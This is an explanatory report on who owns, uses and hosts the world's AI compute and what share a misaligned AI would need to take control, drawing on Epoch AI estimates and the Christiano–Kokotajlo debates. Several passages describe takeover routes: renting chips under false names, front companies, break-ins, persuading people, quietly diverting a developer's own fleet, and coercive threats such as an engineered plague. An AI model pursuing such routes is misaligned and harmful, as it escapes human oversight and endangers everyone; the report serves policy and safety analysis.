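# How concentrated the world's AI compute is, and what share of it a takeover would need

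## What is counted, and what "enough for a takeover" means

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips, housed in data centres, to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest cloud and internet companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that these five held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use a large part of the total, often by renting it.

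Chips are physical and expensive, so outsiders can estimate how many exist and who holds them, which is much harder for algorithms or data. Compute has therefore become a yardstick in debates about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Estimates of the share of the world's AI compute that such a system would need to take control of the world from people differ by more than a factor of a thousand, partly because people disagree about how a takeover would go and partly because they count different things.

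### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, chips run the model on an example, measure how far its output was from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat the process over vast amounts of data. During inference, when the finished model is used, the weights stay fixed. The chips pass a question through the weights, and the model predicts an answer one word at a time.

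Training and inference can use the same hardware because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips do many of these multiplications in parallel. At scale, both need high-performance systems in data centres, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but they judged that inference already took up most AI compute because so many people were using the models. The split varies by company. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

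Developers also need chips for work that falls between the two stages. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists research experiments, generating synthetic training data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), alongside the first large training run and serving users. An operator can move chips between these uses. A misaligned system in control of a data centre could do the same, either to run many copies of itself or to train a successor.

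### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be very useful, so analysts usually express the total as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

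"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. Epoch AI chose it because the major developers now use it widely for both training and inference. For most chips, another precision would give similar ratios.

The unit is an "imperfect proxy", according to the same database's notes, and the H100's successor shows why. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, but Epoch AI groups the two chips together in its sales estimates, partly because Nvidia never published separate figures. The extra memory matters because a running model has to hold its weights in memory and fetch them again for each word it produces, so a chip with fast arithmetic but too little memory is idle much of the time.

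Counting in H100e also leaves out networking. The largest models need many chips that work together and constantly exchange results, and Sastry and colleagues note that developers usually concentrate such clusters in one place to reduce communication overhead. Ten thousand H100s count as the same number of H100e whether they sit in one hall or are scattered over a hundred small sites. The scattered chips might do nearly as well at answering separate questions, but they would do much worse at training a large model, which matters for any scenario in which a system acquires its chips a few at a time.

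Peak operations can also be a poor measure of growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The totals are approximate. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its sales estimates also leave out several smaller families of chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's in-house designs. Epoch AI believes the omitted chips add up to less than a tenth of the world's stock, but a tenth would still be some 2 million H100e, more than any single developer was then known to use. Estimates of this kind are precise enough to distinguish a quarter of the world's compute from a half, but not to detect the presence or absence of a few thousand chips.

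### Sold, operational, owned and used

Four quantities travel under the name of "the world's compute" or "a company's compute", and they can differ widely.

Chip sales are the easiest to estimate because sellers report their revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

Operational compute is smaller, since chips must be delivered and installed before anyone can use them. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and by late that year it took weeks. The lag between sale and use can be longer than that, because Nvidia often books a sale when the chip reaches a server assembler, before the final customer has it. There is no full count of running chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks data centres individually, covered only an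 estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026. Epoch AI therefore estimates operational compute from the total sold one or two quarters earlier. A one-quarter lag gives about 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and a two-quarter lag gives about 12 million.

The choice of base changes every share computed from it:

| Base, end of 2025 | World total | 1 million H100e as a share | Compute equal to half the total |
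|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | about 20 million H100e | 5% | 10 million H100e |
| Operational, one-quarter lag | about 16 million H100e | 6% | 8 million H100e |
| Operational, two-quarter lag | about 12 million H100e | 8% | 6 million H100e |

The operational figure is the better base for assessing a takeover, because chips in a warehouse can't be used for attack or defense. The difference between 5% and 8% is small compared with a dispute that spans a factor of a thousand. The date matters more than the choice of base. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. At that pace, a fleet that stayed at 1 million H100e would fall from 6% of the operational total to about 2% within a year.

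AI chips can be counted by who owns them or by who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the cloud company that holds them, even when another firm runs all its work on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) assigns them to the developer that runs the work. OpenAI and Anthropic are near zero on the first measure and near the top on the second. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Adding xAI's holdings to Anthropic's usage would count those chips twice.

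It is debatable who counts as the user of compute when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to developers' models from their own data centres. The developer may earn money from this compute but be unable to reassign the chips to research. Epoch AI finds that including or excluding it can change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25%.

### What would count as enough

The standard definition of "enough" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". In an online reading group led by KatjaGrace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one participant summarized the term as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This report uses "decisive advantage" in that sense, meaning a lead large enough that its holder can impose its will on everyone else and nobody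 can stop it.

The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to the holder's surroundings, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It also says that domination may require much more than destruction, because the holder may also have to be safe from present and future attack. A system that could black out a continent would not meet the definition if people could still find its data centres afterwards and switch them off.

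Bostrom's definition does not mention compute, which is used in the argument as a stand-in for ability. As the IAPS essay argues, if AI agents become reliable enough, compute may turn directly into many kinds of cognitive labour, and a share of the world's chips would then be something like a share of its skilled workforce. How well compute stands in for ability depends on how much those "other advantages" matter. Surprise, stolen secrets, weapons and human allies could all reduce the share needed for a takeover, and the defenders have their own advantages that a count of chips leaves out.

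"Enough" is also ambiguous about time, since a share can be large enough to win at once, or small but enough to start growth that ends in victory. In the reading group, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others replied that much of the conquest was due to disease and that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in far greater numbers. Some years later, Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system would have help from human factions too. The exchange is thin as military history, but both sides have a point, because the Spaniards' share of the fighting strength was tiny when they landed and had become large by the time they won.

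How long a small share takes to become a large one depends on how fast the holder's compute grows relative to the world's. If a holder starts with a share *s*, and its compute multiplies by *g* each year while the world's multiplies by *w*, its share after *t* years is *s* × (*g*/*w*)^*t*. Epoch AI gives a commercial example in which two developers with 20% of the world's compute between them quadruple it every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At the same relative pace, a holder of 3,000 H100e, or about 0.02% of the operational total at the end of 2025, would need about 27 years to reach half of the world's compute. If its share grew tenfold each year, it would need about three and a half. So anyone who says that a small share is enough needs to explain how it would grow and why nobody would interrupt that growth.

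A group's share of power can also jump even if it buys no chips, as Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the same discussion. If one kind of resource, such as the capacity for AI research, suddenly came to matter far more than all others, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was not too likely, because the change would have to be both abrupt and unforeseen. If others had seen it coming, they would have bought into the same resource beforehand.

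### Compute given and compute obtained

A misaligned system could get compute in two ways. Its developer may provide the compute, by running the model for customers or using it for research inside the company. Or the system may obtain compute that nobody meant it to have, by renting chips under a false name, buying them through a front company, breaking into someone else's data centre or persuading a person to do any of these things for it.

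A system needs to acquire compute only if it needs more than its developer already runs. Acquiring compute may change sales, power, billing or usage records in ways an outside observer could notice. If the system needs no more than its developer already runs, the chips are in place, the electricity contract is signed and the monthly bill stays the same. The share of compute a takeover needs is therefore linked to how visible the takeover would be, but a low estimate of that share does not automatically mean a takeover would be harder to see. The system would still have to acquire even a few thousand chips if it did not already have them.

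A system cannot freely use all the compute it is given, however. A model that answers customers' questions on a million chips would have to divert those chips to use them for its own purposes. Diversion within a developer's own fleet is a borderline case, but it counts here as compute obtained because the developer did not assign the chips to that purpose. No chips change hands and total power demand may hardly change, so the evidence would lie mainly in the developer's records of which jobs ran where.

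### Three answers

Some writers hold that a misaligned system would need as much compute as everyone else combined, about half of the total, or 8 million of the 16 million H100e thought to be running at the end of 2025. Others think it would need only as much as one leading developer already runs. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at that date, roughly a tenth of the total. In the lowest estimates, the system starts with a few thousand chips or fewer, around 0.02% of the world's operational compute, and makes up the difference through skill, stealth or rapid growth.

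## Who owns, uses and hosts the world's AI compute

At the end of 2025, no company owned or used close to half of the world's AI compute. Google, the largest owner, held about a quarter of the AI compute sold. OpenAI, probably the largest user, used about a tenth of the compute in operation. Compute is far more concentrated by country and by supplier, and far less concentrated by site, since the largest campus held only about 3% of the total.

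| Level | Share of the world's AI compute | Date | Method | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Five hyperscalers 71%, of which Google about 25% | End of 2025 | Chipmakers' revenue, divided among buyers with the help of analysts' estimates and capital spending | Each buyer's share of Nvidia's sales |
| Users | Five developers about 38%, of which OpenAI about 11% | End of 2025 | Disclosed power capacity, spending and data-centre records | How many chips were running, and how Google and Meta divide theirs |
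| Countries | United States about 72%, China about 10% | Supplied from 2022 to mid-2026 | Customs records and China's own production | Smuggling and re-exports |
| Sites | Project Rainier about 3%, Colossus 1 about 2% | End of 2025 | Estimates for individual campuses | Rapid expansion since |
| Suppliers | Nvidia over 60% | Since 2022 | Chipmakers' revenue and shipments | Relative performance of different chips |

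The rows have different denominators. The ownership figures are shares of all chips sold, while the use and site figures are shares of the 16 million H100e thought to be running. The country figures cover four and a half years of deliveries. The five developers' share would be 31% instead of 38% if it were measured against all chips sold.

### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) came from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs itself. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. These figures leave roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together. The other 29% belonged to specialised cloud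 companies such as CoreWeave, to xAI, to Chinese firms and to many smaller buyers.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI works out their purchases from the sellers' accounts. It converts Nvidia's revenue into an estimated number of chips and then divides the chips among buyers. To divide them, it starts with the fraction of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that comes from large cloud providers, which Nvidia often reports to investors. That fraction was around 50% for most of 2025. Epoch AI takes "large cloud providers" to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so it adds Meta's purchases and arrives at a little over 55% for the five.

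Epoch AI splits that sum by company using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in early 2025 and Meta for 9.3%. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, Meta 224,000 and Oracle 125,000. The two sets of figures imply similar proportions between the companies.

Estimates of a company's share of Nvidia's sales can be checked against its capital spending. Analysts estimated that Meta bought about 11% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in 2024. If Meta had kept that share in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a smaller part of its capital budget than the year before, which seems unlikely because Meta was rapidly increasing its spending on AI. Epoch AI therefore put Meta's 2025 share at about 13%. The check works less well for Google and Amazon, because both also spend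 heavily on chips they design themselves, and Amazon spends a large part of its budget on warehouses.

Epoch AI counts in-house chips as owned by the company that designs them, so TPUs count as Google's and Trainium chips as Amazon's. With these chips included, five companies own 71% of all AI compute, though they buy only a little over half of Nvidia's output. The counting rule will soon need revising because Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic.

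Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and Epoch AI had to extrapolate them through a year in which Nvidia's shipments, measured in H100e, almost tripled. But Nvidia accounts for only a little over 60% of the world's AI compute, so if the estimate of the five hyperscalers' share of its sales were off by ten percentage points, their 71% share of the total would change by about six points, and they would still own most of it.

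The rise since early 2024 is less certain, because an error that grew over the period could explain much of an eight-point change. The rise may also not continue, since Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. But Google is adding in-house chips quickly. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimate that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

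### Users

Who uses the chips matters more for a takeover than who owns them. A misaligned system at OpenAI would already be running on the chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft, but it could not readily access the rest of Microsoft's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the latest estimates, which cover five developers at the end of 2025. The last two columns divide these estimates by 16 million H100e.

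| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Median share | Interval as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 10.9% | 8–14% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million | 9.9% | 6–16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million H100e | 0.84–1.72 million | 7.4% | 5–11% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million H100e | 0.61–1.64 million | 6.2% | 4–10% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million H100e | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.8% | 3–4% |

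The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the world's operational compute.

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated how much computing a plausible mix of Nvidia chips could do on that power. Its median estimate implies about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e.

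Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, made a second estimate by dividing the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by the hourly prices it may have paid, and got a broadly similar result. At $2 an hour, for example, $16 billion pays for about 900,000 H100s running all year, roughly the average size of a fleet that grows steadily from 390,000 to 1.74 million.

The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's own, though OpenAI is a competitor and hardly a neutral source. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. You suggests that Anthropic's spending may have climbed late in the year, which would reconcile the two figures. Epoch AI considers Anthropic almost certainly well behind OpenAI in 2025, although the intervals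 around its estimates for the two companies overlap.

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommender systems, the models that choose which videos or posts a person sees. By outside estimates, recommender systems used about half of Meta's compute in mid-2025. Mark Zuckerberg then promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute", so its share has probably grown. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are on two well-studied campuses.

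Google owned about 5 million H100e, but DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost everything they used, from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. About 10 million of the 16 million H100e in operation were not being used for the five leading developers' work. Josh You suggests that this compute probably went to smaller language-model companies, openly released models, recommender systems, image and audio generation, biology and robotics.

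You (2026) concluded in May that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute. Their share was 38% if 16 million H100e were running, but 51% on the lower estimate of 12 million. The uncertainty about the developers' own fleets is somewhat smaller. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the developers together used very roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e, or between a third and just under half of the 16 million. You (2026) also estimates that cloud companies' own services based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add as much as five percentage points to the developers' share.

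OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is too narrow to rely on. It is much safer to say that no developer used as much as a quarter of the world's operational compute, since even the top of DeepMind's interval is only 21% of the smaller total. The argument that one leading developer's share is enough for a takeover works equally well with either company. A leading developer's fleet was between 6% and 21% of the world's operational compute, and most likely around a tenth.

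### Countries

The chips' location also matters, because it determines which government could order an operator to shut them down or hand them over. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

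Customs records are informative because nearly every advanced AI chip crosses a border on the way to its buyer. Almost all of these chips go through packaging in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the release.

The American share seems to be growing. According to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investor newsletter that breaks down Epoch AI's figures by period, the United States received 60 to 63% of new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The Taiwanese report also gives the 78% figure. Both sources are secondhand, but their figures are consistent with Epoch AI's 72% for the whole period, which the most recent deliveries affect most.

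An older study reached a similar result with a different method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, compiled a dataset of individual AI supercomputers and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The dataset covers only part of the world's AI compute, because researchers can't include clusters they don't know about, and it may miss more in some countries than in others. In the May 2025 version of the cluster data, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, had only marginal shares. Large technology companies, most of them American, had come to dominate the field.

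The two methods differ by only a few percentage points on the United States' share, but estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%. In Epoch AI's data on owners, Chinese companies hold just over 5% of the compute sold by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad. Juniewicz estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the legal purchases gives about 1.7 million H100e, or between 8 and 9% of the world total, which is close to the customs figure. Epoch AI notes that her median is somewhat higher than other researchers' but well within their confidence intervals.

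*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a higher total of roughly 2.8 million H100e, which would be 14% of all the compute sold by the end of 2025. One writer counted the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made or could reach remotely, and another estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. Their results were about the same, which is encouraging, but the article claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. The total also includes chips in other countries, so it measures what Chinese companies can use rather than what the Chinese government could seize.

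Counting chips instead of computing power overstates China's share of AI compute. According to Banyan Hill, China received 18% of the world's AI chips but less than 10% of the compute, because many of its chips were weaker models. On all of these central estimates, the United States has at least about five times as much AI compute as China.

### Sites

Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that houses much of Anthropic's compute, had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 3.1% of the world's operational compute. Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 300,000 H100e, or 1.9%. You's estimate of around 550,000 H100e for Colossus 1 and its newer neighbour Colossus 2 together leaves about 250,000 for Colossus 2, or 1.6%.

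By November 2026, Epoch AI considered Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre. Its owner was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e there, more than Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025. If the world's operational compute triples in 2026, to about 48 million H100e, a completed Colossus 2 would hold 2.9% of it. That is about the same share as Project Rainier, the largest site a year earlier, had then, although Colossus 2 would be almost three times its size. No Chinese data centre on public record is comparable. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

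These estimates have no uncertainty intervals. The interval for SpaceXAI's total compute, most of which was in the two Colossus campuses, extends only about 10% below the median and 14% above it. Errors of that size would not change the overall conclusion. Even if only 12 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, Project Rainier's share would have been about 4%.

Half of the world's operational compute at that date equaled sixteen Project Rainiers. A system that needed that much would have to control many sites with several owners, probably in more than one country, while one that needed 3,000 H100e could run on 0.6% of Project Rainier.

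Campuses will keep growing as long as there is enough money and electricity. Pilz and colleagues projected that, if the trends they observed continued, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. That power draw is nearly five times what all of OpenAI's data centres could draw at the end of 2025.

### Suppliers

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that Google's and Amazon's designs make up much of the rest. None of the three manufactures its own chips. Epoch AI tracks three critical components of AI chips: processor wafers, memory and packaging. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, prints the processors on silicon wafers and later joins them with memory in a single package, using a technique called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory, which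 holds a model's weights close to the processor.

Few companies have an alternative. Huawei designs AI chips in China, but Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

Dominant suppliers control the growth of AI compute, but unlike owners, they don't control how existing chips are used. Nvidia can't run anything on the chips it has sold, and if TSMC stopped production, the chips already in data centres would keep running. A misaligned system that had to expand by buying chips would depend on a few factories whose output other customers were already competing for.

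Competition for AI chips has become intense. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that chip production was limiting the growth of AI compute. Manufacturers need years to add capacity, according to its paper *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). The hourly price of renting a chip had reportedly risen by about 30% that year. Whatever its purpose, a buyer that wanted to increase its share quickly would have had to outbid the richest companies in the world.

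### The developers' growing share

The world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, though growth may be slowing a little. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep to that pace, growth in the stock will gradually slow toward the same rate. Even so, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 amounted to more compute than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

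OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a seventeenfold increase in two years. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of all the compute sold rose from about 6% to about 9% that year. Anthropic was probably growing faster still. Together the two companies used about 18% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, or 24% if only 12 million H100e were running.

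You expects this share to keep rising, mainly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's budgets are growing faster than everyone else's. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of new capacity. Outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, that would mean about four times as much compute as a year earlier. The hyperscalers were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, which You thinks is enough for the world's stock of AI compute to triple again but not to quadruple.

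Developers can also gain share by renting existing chips. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it added the equivalent of a quarter of its end-of-2025 fleet, and SpaceXAI lost the use of those chips. The five leading developers could also rent from the 62% of operational compute they were not using, if they can outbid its current users.

The argument has weak points, some of which You acknowledges. Two years of data are not enough to establish a trend. Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how fast their frontier labs are growing, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be growing faster than the world total without gaining on their closest rivals. Some of the evidence for later years consists of OpenAI's own plans, which it may not carry out, including an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The direction of change in 2025 is still fairly secure, because OpenAI's capacity, by its own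 disclosures, grew much faster than the world's that year.

If OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling every year while the world's tripled, its share would rise from 11% to about 14.5% by the end of 2026 and reach half in early 2031. If the world's compute grew only 2.5 times a year, OpenAI's share would reach half in the spring of 2029. You doubts that such growth could last that long. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. You thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Without such a boom, a single developer could reach half of the world's compute only by taking over chips that its rivals now use.

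## The view that a takeover needs a share to rival everyone else's

A misaligned system that held 1% of the world's AI compute would face opponents with 99 times as much. People who think it would need about half to take over accept that it might be extremely capable, but they expect its opponents to have AI of similar quality. If a chip does the same amount of useful work whoever controls it, the system can't expect to win until it has closed most of the gap, which takes time and many chips.

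### The symmetry argument

Paul Christiano set out the best-known form of this argument in 2019. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has and each pursuing influence in the same way. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans together should expect to keep 99%.

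Christiano took the symmetry step from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, who had proved it for a simple class of games. In these games each player chooses an action, and rules that treat all players alike divide a fixed prize among them. If there are a hundred players, ninety-nine can each independently copy whatever policy the other follows, which gives everyone an expected 1% of the prize. The result holds even if such a large alliance couldn't keep a shared plan secret from its opponent. Taylor also showed that a majority can take almost everything in some games. For example, if only the players who pick the most popular action share the prize, a majority can secretly agree on a random action, which outsiders can only guess.

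"Expect" has its statistical meaning here. If one winner takes everything, an AI with 1% of the resources has a 1% chance of winning, and it needs half of them for an even chance. A system with little to lose might still try despite a low chance of success, so the argument is more about how often attempts would succeed than how often they would happen.

Christiano called the central premise the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later how to use it. "Stealing" is a term from game theory and doesn't involve spying. Christiano imagines that the humans' own AI would find good plans by the same methods as the unaligned one. His clearest example is gathering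 resources, where an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one would, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Buying compute fits this description well, since chip sellers will sell to anyone who can pay.

The symmetry argument also depends on the humans using their 99%, and on that 99% covering everything that matters in the contest. Whether defenders would act is a separate dispute. A system with half of the world's AI compute but no factories, power stations or soldiers would hold much less than half of the world's resources, so the argument, taken literally, could imply that half of the compute is too little for a takeover.

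### Where the symmetry could break

Christiano regarded the assumption as a plausible default and listed eleven ways it could fail. He considered AI alignment the most important of these. If people can build very capable AI but can't make it pursue their goals, building it is a good strategy for advancing whatever goals the AI happens to have and a bad one for advancing anyone else's.

This exception is hard to dismiss. A misaligned system exists only if its developer has failed to align it, and unless other developers have done better, much of the remaining 99% of compute may be running AI that is no more trustworthy. One reviewer of Christiano's essay was unsure how the world would reach the 99-to-1 starting point. He could imagine it if people had mostly solved alignment and a few unaligned systems then appeared by accident or through malice, and the symmetry argument is strongest in that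 case.

Several other exceptions arise because humans have weaknesses that software lacks. An AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. Christiano noted that machines also depend on complex infrastructure, which might be a greater or lesser weakness. He was more concerned about persuasion, because it could matter before AI becomes very powerful. People can isolate themselves from a disease, but cutting themselves off from all conversation would do them far more harm. Some goals may also be easier to promote than others, so a group with simple, catchy values could win people over by methods that a group with subtler values couldn't copy.

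Threats are a problem for the majority even when nobody is fragile. In Christiano's example, a group with 1% of the influence threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split. The other 99% can't make the same threat, because they want the world to survive. He had no firm view of how serious this was but could imagine it being a big deal. An actor willing to risk the world's destruction can also use productive but dangerous methods that a cautious majority has to avoid.

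He was less worried about changes in human values from one generation to the next, although he thought this was the main way strategy-stealing had failed in the past. He also expected only a one-time loss from people who spend their resources on the present because they care more about it than the long-term future.

Some readers objected that copying is useless against a first strike, since the victim learns of the strategy too late. Others replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy was available from the start. That answers the objection in principle, but in practice the defenders could have struck first only if they had known they had an opponent.

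The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* reduces much of this to whether the majority can understand the strategy and carry it out. In its example, a hedge fund that knows only that its rival makes money by training a machine-learning model needs skilled engineers to do the same, but with the rival's source code and data it could copy the model without such engineers. By the same reasoning, defenders with access to equally capable AI could match a strategy that no human would have thought of.

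One reviewer of Christiano's essay said that Christiano came out believing the assumption was mostly true, while the reviewer thought the list showed it was mostly false. The share of compute a takeover would need depends on how the assumption fails. A plague, a credible threat or a surprise attack might let a small holder win while it is still small. Better planning or persuasion would more likely let it grow faster than its rivals, and it would still have to get through that period of growth.

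### The market argument

Christiano has also argued from economics that no single project is likely to get far ahead of everyone else. He made the argument in a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of the future as an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, but still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

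His case rested on lead times. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would. A project could gain such a lead without innovating more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret. Investors or a rich parent company would fund it in the meantime.

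The historical claim is shaky. Kokotajlo's main illustration was the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. One reader replied that its tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. An advanced AI project would similarly depend on chips, electricity and spare parts from the economy it was trying to outpace.

Christiano objected that a company that keeps its technology secret instead of selling it falls behind, because companies that sell theirs can spend the proceeds on more research and compute. He made a similar point about compute. If an input is about to let its holder take over the world, buyers should already be spending a large part of the world's income on it. A project with more of that input than everyone else combined would be one of the largest economic actors on Earth, closer to a coalition of states than a company. A small project could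 get there only if the market had badly mispriced the input.

Kokotajlo answered that he had meant more compute than any single rival, which a project could have while holding a tiny fraction of the total. Christiano objected that if being the biggest project is so valuable, investors have an overwhelming reason to pool their money in one enormous project. The leader would remain a small part of the market only if they all missed that opportunity, and he called such a miss "a really gigantic market failure".

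Kokotajlo's argument was stronger for governments, because a state can tax its whole economy to fund a secret project. The project's budget then grows with the economy even if the project sells nothing. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as growth accelerated. The two still disagreed about companies.

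Kokotajlo later withdrew his central argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart in distance as they accelerate, but stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, as public research would push all projects, the gap in seconds shrinks. Keeping a three-year lead while progress is ten times faster would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

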